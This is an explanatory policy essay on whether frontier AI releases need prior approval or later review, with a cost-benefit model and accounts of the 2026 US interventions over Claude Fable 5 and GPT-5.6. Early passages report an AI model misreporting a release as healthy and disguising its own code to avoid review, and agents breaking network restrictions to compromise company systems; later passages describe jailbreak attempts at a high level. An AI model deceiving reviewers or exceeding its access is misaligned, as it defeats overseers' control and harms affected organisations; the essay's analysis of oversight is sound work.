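# Ex ante veto versus post hoc review for high-risk AI deployment decisions

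## What is the difference between a veto before release and a review afterwards?

Under an ex ante veto, a risky action may not begin until someone independent of the applicant approves it. A post hoc review is an independent examination after the action has begun, and the reviewer may or may not have the power to halt or reverse it. Drug regulators use both, since they decide whether a medicine may go on sale and can withdraw it later. Governments, researchers and AI companies now disagree about how to apply the two to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Such a model might help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and the developer may be unable to take it back once it is released.

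The decision at issue is the deployment decision, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines as releasing an AI system as a standalone model, an application or a service. In practice a release is a series of steps, and an outsider could intervene at any of them.

### The path of one model

On June 9, 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, that share one set of weights. Weights are the numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains, and whoever holds them can run the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the launch, reports that engineers saved snapshots of the model during training and that staff tested several of them for dangerous capabilities. Employees also used the model extensively before release. The faults Anthropic lists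 include the model reporting a production release as healthy without sufficient checking, and trying to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review.

Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Outside organisations also tested the model, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. All of this was pre-deployment testing, which means testing a model's capabilities and safeguards before release.

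Anthropic then used a staged release, which gives a model to a few chosen users first and to everyone later. In April it had offered an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group that defends critical software. In June those partners received Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, while the general public got Fable 5, in which separate AI systems screen requests and send most queries about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic later suspended and then restored access to both, which it could do because it had kept the weights.

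Some developers also release open weights, which means they publish the model's parameters and nobody can recall the copies. The Chinese company Moonshot opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on July 16, 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 took 264 days to go from announcement to published weights, whereas DeepSeek-R1's weights were available on the first day. An outsider who wants a model withdrawn has to act before the weights are published. By contrast, the developer of a closed model can in theory restrict or block access when someone misuses it, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) points out.

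Each step could be subject to a veto beforehand and a review afterwards, though the reviewer can achieve less as the model spreads.

| Stage | What a veto could hold back | What a later review could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The start of a large training run | Stop the run, or make the developer secure the weights |
| Internal use | Work by the model inside the company | Inspect the logs and restrict the use |
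| Outside testing | The next step, until testers finish | Check whether the developer acted on the results |
| Staged release | Access for the first chosen users | Cut off a short, known list of users |
| General release | Access for the public | Suspend the service, though not undo past harm |
| Open weights | Publication of the parameters | Penalise the developer, while the copies stay in circulation |

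Most people picture the veto at general release, but a veto there would not cover what happens to a model earlier. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) noted that developers test models on crowdworkers and use them internally before any wide launch, and that models may be stolen even earlier. The gap has since grown more serious. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that increasingly use highly capable models to automate their own AI research, with limited external oversight. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that most of the definitions of "deploy" it examined could be read more broadly than public release, and that some explicitly cover internal use.

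AI systems can cause harm before release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) recounts how, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company. No human directed the individual steps, and the agents reached outside systems without any release decision. A veto at launch would have come too late to prevent this. Review afterwards was also slow, as engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

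For this reason, some proposals spread approval over several stages. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a scheme that borrows from US aircraft certification. A developer needs authorisation before it trains a model above a large computing threshold. During training, the regulator sets a list of requirements, and after training the developer must pass an experiment for each one before it may deploy the model. Conditions continue to apply after deployment.

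### Four features that tell them apart

Whether a check counts as before or after release depends on the **release step** in question. If a government examines a model after the developer's partners have received it but before the public does, the check is a post hoc review of the partner release and, if the government can refuse, an ex ante veto over the public one. The US interventions of 2026 came both before and after release. In one of them, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*).

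A veto is binding by definition, whereas a post hoc review may end in only a published finding or in a suspension order, which is a government order to stop or restrict a model already in use or under development. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. They write that at most AI laboratories, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Even a regulator with the power to intervene may not use it. The Swiss financial regulator had strong powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had expressed concerns about it for years, but it never used the strongest of those powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

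**Independence** depends on who appoints, pays and can dismiss the decider. NASA uses a separate team, with its own managers and budget, for software on which astronauts' lives depend, and Rosenbacke and colleagues would hold AI supervisors to the same standard. Their counterexample is the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing was allowed to check on the regulator's behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

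**The standard applied** can be broad or narrow. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" with a rule that prescribes a specific test for dangerous capabilities. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. The standard also determines how closely the decider examines a release. An authoriser, the person or body that holds the ex ante veto, may judge the release afresh or only check whether the applicant's reasoning holds up. A later reviewer must also avoid hindsight bias, because the outcome is already known. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the reviewer judge the decision rather than the outcome, by asking whether the company disclosed its evidence, stated its uncertainty and answered warnings in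 writing.

### What does not count as a veto

Several arrangements resemble a veto but lack one of these features. Advisory testing is the easiest to confuse with a veto, because it also happens before release and often involves a government. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as the UK's AI Security Institute was then called, described itself as "not a regulator" and stated that it was not responsible for the release decisions of the companies whose systems it evaluates. Nor are its tests "government safety certificates", as the institute later put it, although they do give governments a basis for deciding whether to intervene. For example, in a brief testing window for Fable 5, the institute's testers made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past a model's safeguards, and Anthropic reported this in the same announcement that launched the product. The decision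 to launch, which may well have been right, was Anthropic's to make.

Notification is weaker still. The developer tells an authority what it is about to do and then does it. Notification is easily confused with approval. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades how well AI deployment is controlled, groups approval, licensing and filing requirements in one indicator, and suspension and withdrawal in another. A filing requirement that leaves the developer free to proceed is a form of notification. Notification with a waiting period begins to resemble a veto. US drug law worked this way from 1938. A manufacturer had to submit evidence of safety, and the regulator had 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. If the regulator did not act in time, the drug went on sale.

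A company's own release decision is binding and comes before release, but the company is judging its own model. At Anthropic, a company officer makes the final determination of how a new model affects the company's risk assessment, and outside evaluators' work contributes to both that determination and the launch decision. Internal checks can be strict. Before a rocket launch, a single "no-go" from any station holds the countdown. A laboratory could adopt the same rule, but it could also change it.

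One scheme can use both a veto before release and a review afterwards. According to *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in June 2026 that frontier models be tested and audited, and that their release be blocked or reversed if they fall short of safety standards. Blocking a release requires an ex ante veto, while reversing one requires a post hoc review with the authority to undo it.

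### Who bears the cost of inaction

Authorities are slow, understaffed and sometimes distracted, so the effect of their inaction matters a great deal. A veto blocks release until an authority approves the model, so a delay holds up both the developer and the people the model would have helped. If the review comes after release, the model stays in use until an authority stops it, and people remain exposed to any harm in the meantime.

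The burden of proof also shifts. An applicant for approval must show that the release is acceptable, whereas a reviewer who wants to stop a model in use must usually show that something is wrong with it. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, traces these two defaults to rival schools of thought. Strong versions of the precautionary principle place the burden on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity. Advocates of "permissionless innovation" would allow new technology by default and deal with problems as they arise.

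Dealing with problems after release works only if someone can still fix them. Bocconi University gives the example of a government that lets an oil-drilling project go ahead in a sensitive area and keeps the option of shutting it down, provided that reversal does not cost too much. In 1937 an American company shipped 633 crates of a liquid drug that nobody had tested for toxicity and that turned out to contain a poison. *Certified Safe* recounts how federal officials sent out nearly all their inspectors and chemists to retrieve it. The drug was in bottles that inspectors could find and count, and they recovered the 234 gallons that were left, but by then more than 100 people had died.

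Economists treat withdrawal as a separate regulatory instrument. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a regulator that can require approval before a product enters the market, order its withdrawal as bad news accumulates, or hold the firm liable for harm. Liability also applies after release, but it works through the prospect of paying damages and does not need a reviewer with the power to withdraw the product.

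### Two kinds of error

Any authoriser will sometimes make a false approval, which lets through something that should have been stopped, or a false refusal, which stops something that should have been let through. These names are clearer than the statistical terms "type I error" and "type II error", which the literature on regulation uses inconsistently. Kaivanto uses "type I error" to mean mistakenly blocking an innovation, while Carpenter and Ting, who study drug approval, use it to mean approving a bad product.

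False approvals and false refusals need not fall evenly on applicants. Carpenter and Ting assume that the regulator knows less about the product than the firm does, which is surely true of AI as well. In their model, when the period of experiments before submission is short, false approvals are more likely for large firms, which can experiment cheaply, and false refusals are more likely for small ones. When the period is long, the pattern reverses.

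Wrongful approvals are also easier to see than wrongful refusals. A harmful product on the market produces victims and headlines, while the absence of a useful one attracts little notice. In an opinion piece hostile to the US drug regulator, the Cato Institute (2016) argues that officials therefore lean towards refusing, because wrongful refusals do less damage to their careers. Even if that is wrong about officials' motives, the difference in visibility remains. It also limits post hoc review, because a reviewer can discover a false approval by following up a release, but there is no record of what an unreleased model would have done.

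Kaivanto describes an amber light, between red and green, under which the regulator waits and monitors. One way to do this is a regulatory sandbox, a trial of limited length and scale. Kaivanto thinks sandboxes are a poor fit for general-purpose models, because nobody can credibly say in advance how much harm a mistake would do.

Outsiders can most easily measure the approval rate, which is the share of decided applications that the authoriser approves. The refusal rate is the remaining share, and it leaves out applications that the applicant withdraws or rewrites before the decision. The approval rate alone cannot prove rubber-stamping, which means approving applications without a check that would catch defective ones.

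There are few AI decisions of this sort to count, but a great many decisions on surveillance warrants. In this long-running system, an independent authoriser must agree before the police or an intelligence agency may act, officials count the decisions, and inspectors later review what the agencies did. Under the UK's version, the double lock, a minister or senior officer and then a judicial commissioner (a serving or former senior judge who reviews surveillance warrants under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016) must both approve an intrusive warrant.

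## When is it worth making a developer wait for approval?

A veto delays harmless models along with dangerous ones, so its value depends on how well the alternatives work. Economists who study accidents usually compare safety rules with liability, which uses the threat of damages to make firms careful. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine whether that threat is enough: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents, and that the state should directly constrain activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment.

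### Shavell's factors and the frontier developer

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) models a firm that can make an accident less likely by spending more on care. Ideally, the firm would keep spending until the last dollar reduced the expected harm by one dollar. A firm that faces only liability stops sooner, because it considers only the harm it might do or the assets it might lose, whichever is smaller, multiplied by the chance that anyone sues. For example, a firm with $10 billion in assets that could do $50 billion of damage and has an even chance of escaping suit will take the precautions that suit a $5 billion accident.

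A safety rule avoids this problem, but in Shavell's model the regulator cannot tell firms apart, so it sets a single standard for all of them. Low-risk firms then spend too much on care, and the riskiest firms spend too little. Regulation therefore works better than liability when firms pose similar risks, or when they have few assets or are rarely sued.

Developers know their own models better than regulators do, which favours liability over prior approval. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. LawAI, a legal research organisation, argued in comments on a draft Californian report that courts decide after the harm, on a fuller factual record, whereas an approval regime requires policymakers to identify the right precautions early, in a field still working out its best practices. But an authoriser who examines one model at a time is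 better placed than Shavell's regulator, who has to write one standard for everybody. Schuett and colleagues also think regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Applying for approval also makes the developer hand over evidence, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that the current secrecy of AI development benefits nobody.

Governments sometimes know things that developers don't. For example, an intelligence agency may know which groups are trying to build a weapon. Shavell extended the model to cover a regulator with such information, and found that liability works worse when firms underestimate the danger. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects frontier developers to underestimate it, because the industry is young and its founders tend to be overconfident.

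Whether a developer could pay depends on the size of the disaster. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, took $20 billion as roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one firm and asked which developers could survive a judgment of that size. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, but start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt and leave their victims only partly compensated. OpenAI and Anthropic might raise the money if investors remained willing to fund them. Those estimates rest on company finances from mid-2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $2 billion. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), put the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at $100 billion by July 2026. A $20 billion judgment would now hurt either company without necessarily ruining it, so liability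 has become a more credible threat to them.

The harms that people most want a veto to prevent are too large for a developer to compensate. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 cost tens of billions of dollars. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011) point out that full compensation was feasible only because BP had unusually deep pockets. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, interviewed in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), calls some harms "practically non-compensable". If an AI system killed a million people, no developer or insurer could pay the damages, and after a bad enough catastrophe there might be no working courts in which to sue.

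Insurance fills little of this gap. Trout finds that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. CSIS, a Washington think tank, recommends in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that Congress prepare a federal backstop for AI losses that private insurers cannot absorb. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers put their own capital behind their judgment of the risk. If the law forbade release without cover, insurers could in effect veto a release by declining to insure it.

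A developer might also never face a lawsuit because, as Shavell notes, people may be unable to trace the harm to its source, or the harm may be spread thinly across many people. Sometimes the source is clear. Reti and Weil describe seven families who sued AI developers in November 2025 over chatbots that they accused of inducing psychosis and encouraging suicide. But someone who catches an engineered disease may never learn whether a model helped its maker, let alone which model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting participating developers from tort claims over misuse by their users, though not from claims over their own use of a model or claims under other statutes. If legislators adopted that shield, they would remove the threat of damages for many of the harms a veto is supposed to prevent, so they would need a stronger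 check before deployment.

Liability is cheaper to administer than prior approval, because courts spend money only when someone sues, whereas an authoriser has to examine every application. *Certified Safe* argues that few models would need examining, because reaching dangerous capabilities takes a very large investment, but it concedes that a threshold based on computing power might fail to exclude safe models. For frontier AI, the regulator's payroll is probably minor anyway. Delay is the larger burden, and it falls on developers and their customers.

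### Using both

In Shavell's 1983 model, governments do best to combine regulation and liability whenever liability works imperfectly but still has some deterrent effect. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the firms that pose the greatest risks will exceed it for fear of damages. If firms have very few assets or are hardly ever sued, liability adds nothing and the regulator should set the standard as though it did not exist. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also found the two complementary when there is uncertainty. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* makes a similar case for accidents that kill or badly injure people, because damages then only partly compensate the victim.

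AI policy writers disagree over whether approval before deployment or liability afterward should lead. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) responds to three writers who saw lawsuits as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrived. Weil's case is strongest for harms that a developer could pay for and a court could trace, and weak for a pandemic.

### A rule for adding a veto

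Suppose a government already has a post hoc review that can suspend a model, and is deciding whether to add an ex ante veto. The comparison needs the quantities below, all with invented values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the model is dangerous | 2% |
| s | Chance that the authoriser catches a dangerous model | 50% |
| H | Harm if nobody stops the model | $50 billion |
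| q | Chance that later review stops it | 60% |
| λ | Share of the harm done before later review stops it | 30% |
| f | Chance that the authoriser refuses a safe model | 2% |
| L | Loss from refusing a safe model | $5 billion |
| D | Cost of a 30-day wait at $10 million a day | $300 million |

If a dangerous model is released without a veto, there is a probability 1−q that nobody stops it and it does the full harm, H. With probability q the reviewer stops it, but only after it has done λH. The average harm is therefore H·[(1−q) + qλ], or H·[1−q(1−λ)]. With the figures in the table, that is 58% of $50 billion, or $29 billion.

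The veto prevents this harm only if the model is dangerous and the authoriser notices, so the gain is

p·s·H·[1−q(1−λ)]

which is 2% × 50% × $29 billion, or $290 million.

The veto delays every model, safe or not, which costs D. The authoriser also refuses some safe models, which costs (1−p)·f·L on average, here 98% × 2% × $5 billion, or $98 million. The total is $398 million, so on these figures the veto costs $108 million more than it saves.

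Delay makes up three-quarters of that cost. The US review window of 2026 is 30 days, but a careful authoriser who finished in 19 would roughly break even. Speeding up the review could therefore matter as much as making it more accurate.

Better post hoc review also weakens the case for a veto. If reviewers caught 90% of dangerous models after only a tenth of the harm, the gain from a veto would fall to $95 million. That is less than the cost of false refusals alone, so a veto would not be worthwhile even if the decision were instant.

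### Releases that nobody can undo

Open weights change the result because nobody can recall the copies, so q is effectively zero. The gain from a veto rises to 2% × 50% × $50 billion, or $500 million, while the cost stays at $398 million. The wait is now justified, even though the chance of danger and the authoriser are the same.

| Case, with the other values unchanged | Gain from the veto | Cost of the veto |
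|---|---|---|
| Model the developer can withdraw | $290 million | $398 million |
| Model the developer can withdraw, 15-day wait | $290 million | $248 million |
| Model the developer can withdraw, 4% chance of danger | $580 million | $396 million |
| Open weights | $500 million | $398 million |
| Open weights, 1% chance of danger | $250 million | $399 million |

A release can be irreversible even if the weights stay private. If the harm comes quickly, a recall achieves little. With λ at 90% instead of 30%, the gain for a model that runs only on the company's own servers is $470 million, nearly as much as for open weights. The company also couldn't recall the model if someone stole the weights.

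Officials may also leave a recall power unused, as the Swiss regulator did with its strongest powers over Credit Suisse. *In Praise of Some Ex Post Regulation* (2016), a reply to a scholar who preferred acting beforehand, discusses time inconsistency, in which an authority announces a strict policy and then finds it convenient to relent. An authority might well relent when a model has millions of customers. Estimates of q should therefore consider whether reviewers would be willing to suspend a popular product, as well as whether they would spot the danger.

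Refusals, on the other hand, are usually reversible. An authoriser who turns down a safe model in March can approve it in May, so L is the loss from two more months' waiting, not the value of the whole product. This is a reason to err towards refusal when the developer plans to publish the weights. With a model like Kimi K3, which Moonshot hosted before it published the weights, an authoriser could also let the hosted service start at once and hold back only the publication. The wait would do less harm because customers could already use the model.

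### Where the formula could mislead

The formula assumes that the two checks fail independently, so that later review is no better or worse at catching the models an authoriser would have stopped than at catching others. But both might run the same tests, and so catch and miss the same models. If reviewers would later stop 90% of the models that the veto catches, instead of 60%, the gain for a model that can be withdrawn falls from $290 million to $185 million. If the authoriser is good at finding what reviewers tend to miss, so that reviewers would stop only 30% of those models, the gain rises to $395 million. A government that adds a veto should therefore give the authoriser different evidence from the reviewers, such as classified intelligence or access to the developer's internal logs.

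The estimates of p and H are the weakest part of the calculation. Another article from LawAI describes some researchers who regard catastrophe as probable and imminent and others who think the fear is overblown, and it argues that such disagreement paralyses regulation that tries to act in advance. The formula cannot resolve the disagreement, but it does show how much agreement a decision requires. With the other figures unchanged, a veto is worthwhile once p exceeds about 2.7% for a model that the developer can withdraw, or about 1.6% for open weights. People who disagree about whether p is 5% or 20% can therefore still agree to require approval. Those who disagree about whether it is 0.1% or 10% cannot, unless they also disagree about H in a way that cancels out the difference.

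A simple average also treats a 2% chance of losing $50 billion as equal to a certain loss of $1 billion. Most people would pay extra to avoid the gamble, particularly if the loss is in lives, so the formula undervalues the veto.

Requiring approval might also change how developers behave. A company that expects a serious examination may repair its model before applying, so p falls and the authoriser gets no visible credit. It may also become careless and leave the authoriser to find the faults, or use the model internally without permission. *Certified Safe* lists such internal use among the main challenges for an approval regime. I would guess the first effect is larger, but nobody has measured it for AI.

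The formula counts the wait purely as a loss, but some of it may improve safety. For example, defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview had time to find and repair weaknesses before the public got a model of the same class. If a month's delay lets defenders prevent even $110 million of damage, the veto in the main example becomes worthwhile. But delay can also do harm, because people can't yet use the new model to repair software or treat patients. The $10 million a day should include these losses as well as the developer's lost revenue, and the wait should exclude any days the developer would have spent on testing anyway.

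### Would somebody else release it anyway?

Opponents of a veto argue that it constrains only developers who comply with it. A foreign company, or anyone who publishes open weights from another country, could release a comparable model while the domestic developer waits. They say the harm would happen anyway, and the country with the veto would also lose business. *Catastrophic Liability* accepts that difficulties with international coordination may limit what its proposals can achieve.

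The formula can account for this objection by reducing the gain by r, the share of the harm that would have come from somebody else's model anyway. In the open-weights example, the veto stops being worthwhile once r passes about 20%, so the objection can defeat the case for waiting even if it is only partly right.

Supporters reply that substitution reduces the harm from delay as well as the benefit, because customers who can use a rival's model lose less while they wait. The developer still loses sales, which matters a good deal to its government but much less to the world as a whole. Supporters add that a country can apply the rule to every model sold in its market, including foreign ones, as drug regulators do. That protects domestic firms from being undercut at home, but it doesn't stop people from downloading weights from abroad.

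A common rule can also reduce the pressure on developers to race. Trout describes developers who compete so intensely for market share that they underinvest in safety, and who share the risk that one firm's disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident did to nuclear power's. A company that pauses alone loses ground to the rest. If a rule makes them all wait, the companies it covers can't get ahead of one another by rushing.

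The value of a veto depends on how soon equivalent models will be available. If a rival needs six months to match a model, a veto can delay the harm by six months, which gives defenders time to prepare. If an equivalent model is already free to download, a veto can prevent little. An authoriser should therefore measure p and H by what the new model adds to the models already available, and quickly approve any model that adds nothing dangerous.

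## What happened when the US government intervened before and after AI releases in 2026?

In June 2026, the US government intervened in the release of two frontier models, one after its launch and one before. On June 12, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5, three days after its launch. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies at the White House's request. By July 9, the public could use both models.

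These cases are the closest thing yet to a direct comparison of post hoc review and ex ante veto for frontier AI, but the comparison is poor because officials were still writing their rules and the two companies had very different relationships with the government.

### Claude Fable 5, stopped after release

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same weights, but smaller AI systems called classifiers screen Fable 5's requests and answers. Anyone who got completely past those classifiers would therefore have something close to Mythos 5. Anthropic estimates that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, so officials had reason to take a jailbreak seriously.

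The government had also had a chance to examine the model before launch. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a directive from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. US rules count giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the country. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

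According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which began the nonprofit's lawsuit for government records, the company had ninety minutes to comply. Protect Democracy also says officials had never before used this export power to control access to an AI model.

The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic learned by word of mouth that the government believed someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model into identifying a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic had earlier described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

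Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models, and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. If those tests are right, the technique gave attackers almost nothing they could not already get elsewhere, and the suspension prevented almost no harm.

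Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published its own evidence. Officials may have worried less about the reported flaws than about what else the same jailbreak could unlock in a Mythos-class model, and a cautious official could reasonably have wanted time to find out. But the order was a strange way to get that time. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, so a ban on foreigners would have left much of the danger in place if Anthropic had been able to apply it as written. Officials seem to have relied on export law, which let them restrict foreigners, because it was available.

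Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that no developer can yet build safeguards that resist every jailbreak, as it had said when it launched the model. It also argued that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would, if the standard were applied consistently, mean stopping every new frontier model from every company. But in the same statement it supported a government power to block unsafe deployments, provided that officials used it under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

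On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Protect Democracy says their names and the criteria for choosing them are not public. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after nearly three weeks offline.

Before that happened, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also interrupts harmless coding and debugging work more often, a lasting drawback for users. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic's list of commitments includes earlier and wider access for government testers to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks,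 and staff and computing power for joint research. The post-release intervention therefore gave the government more access before Anthropic's next release.

Officials' two accounts of the outcome are hard to reconcile. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce secretary, wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. That is a much vaguer standard than whether a known jailbreak still works. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that was true of the old safeguards, one part of the department had suspended a model that another part thought was well protected.

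CAISI may not be free to settle the matter. Gizmodo, citing a *Wall Street Journal* story based on unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on model reviews.

Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs, and how easily someone could learn of it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first measure, because weaker models performed as well. A shared scale would help an authoriser before release as much as a reviewer afterwards, but the companies drafting this one will also be judged against it.

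### GPT-5.6, held back before release

On June 24, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company's next model would go first to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked for this, The Information reported. The request came from two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

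A person familiar with the request told Axios that officials made it because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of the safeguards. Altman spoke to Lutnick, who wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model. Nobody publicly alleged a particular fault in GPT-5.6, whereas officials had done so with Fable 5.

OpenAI's results partly support the comparison with Mythos. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that Sol, the largest of three versions, was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws while using about a third as much output. In trials on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "critical" level in its internal safety policy. The company had also used more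 than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks.

On June 26 OpenAI opened the preview to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Accounts differ on who chose them. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which sounds like notification. But Altman had told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder. If the memo is accurate, officials held something close to an ex ante veto over each customer, which is more detailed control than deciding whether a model may go on sale. Also on June 26, officials were deciding which organisations could regain access to Mythos 5.

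OpenAI had planned an open launch but complied with the request. Altman posted that the change was "bad news". In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and network defenders. The company accepted the limit as the strongest path to a broad release within weeks, and asked for a repeatable process for later models.

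Cooperating was a risk, but approval came fairly quickly. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved the broad launch, which followed on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. Officials have not disclosed learning anything in those thirteen days that they could not have learned after a normal launch. The approved partners got a head start on finding and fixing weaknesses in their own systems, while other defenders had to wait for the broad launch.

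### Executive Order 14409

Officials were applying rules to OpenAI that were not yet finished. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, a week before Fable 5 launched. Axios reported that infighting over how restrictive and how mandatory the scheme should be had delayed the order for weeks.

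Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified set of benchmarks for AI models' cybersecurity capabilities and a voluntary framework for dealing with developers. The director of the National Security Agency, which carries out electronic spying, would use the benchmarks to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to the model, and work with officials to select "trusted partners" who will receive it early.

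The benchmarks measure only cyber skills. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone build a biological weapon would not reach the threshold, although many people would want a veto for that kind of model.

Under the order, the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to give it to "other trusted partners". News reports usually describe this as a review before public release, but the public release comes only after the partner stage. For GPT-5.6, the partner stage took 13 days. A full review followed by a partner stage of the same length would delay a public launch by 43 days. At an assumed cost of $10 million a day, the delay would cost up to $430 million instead of $300 million, less whatever value the partners got from early access. OpenAI could avoid much of that loss because the government had been looking at GPT-5.6 before the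 launch date.

Section 3 of the order ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Supporters of the order cite this clause when they call the scheme voluntary, and it does mean that a developer can decline to take part without breaking any rule in section 3.

But the clause limits only that section. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including export control, so Commerce could suspend Fable 5 ten days after Trump disclaimed licensing without contradicting the wording of the order. Section 5 also gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court. A developer whose review ran past 30 days could launch anyway or complain, but it could not sue under the order.

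### The unpublished framework

The White House met its own deadline, with an official telling reporters that the framework was complete by the start of August. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

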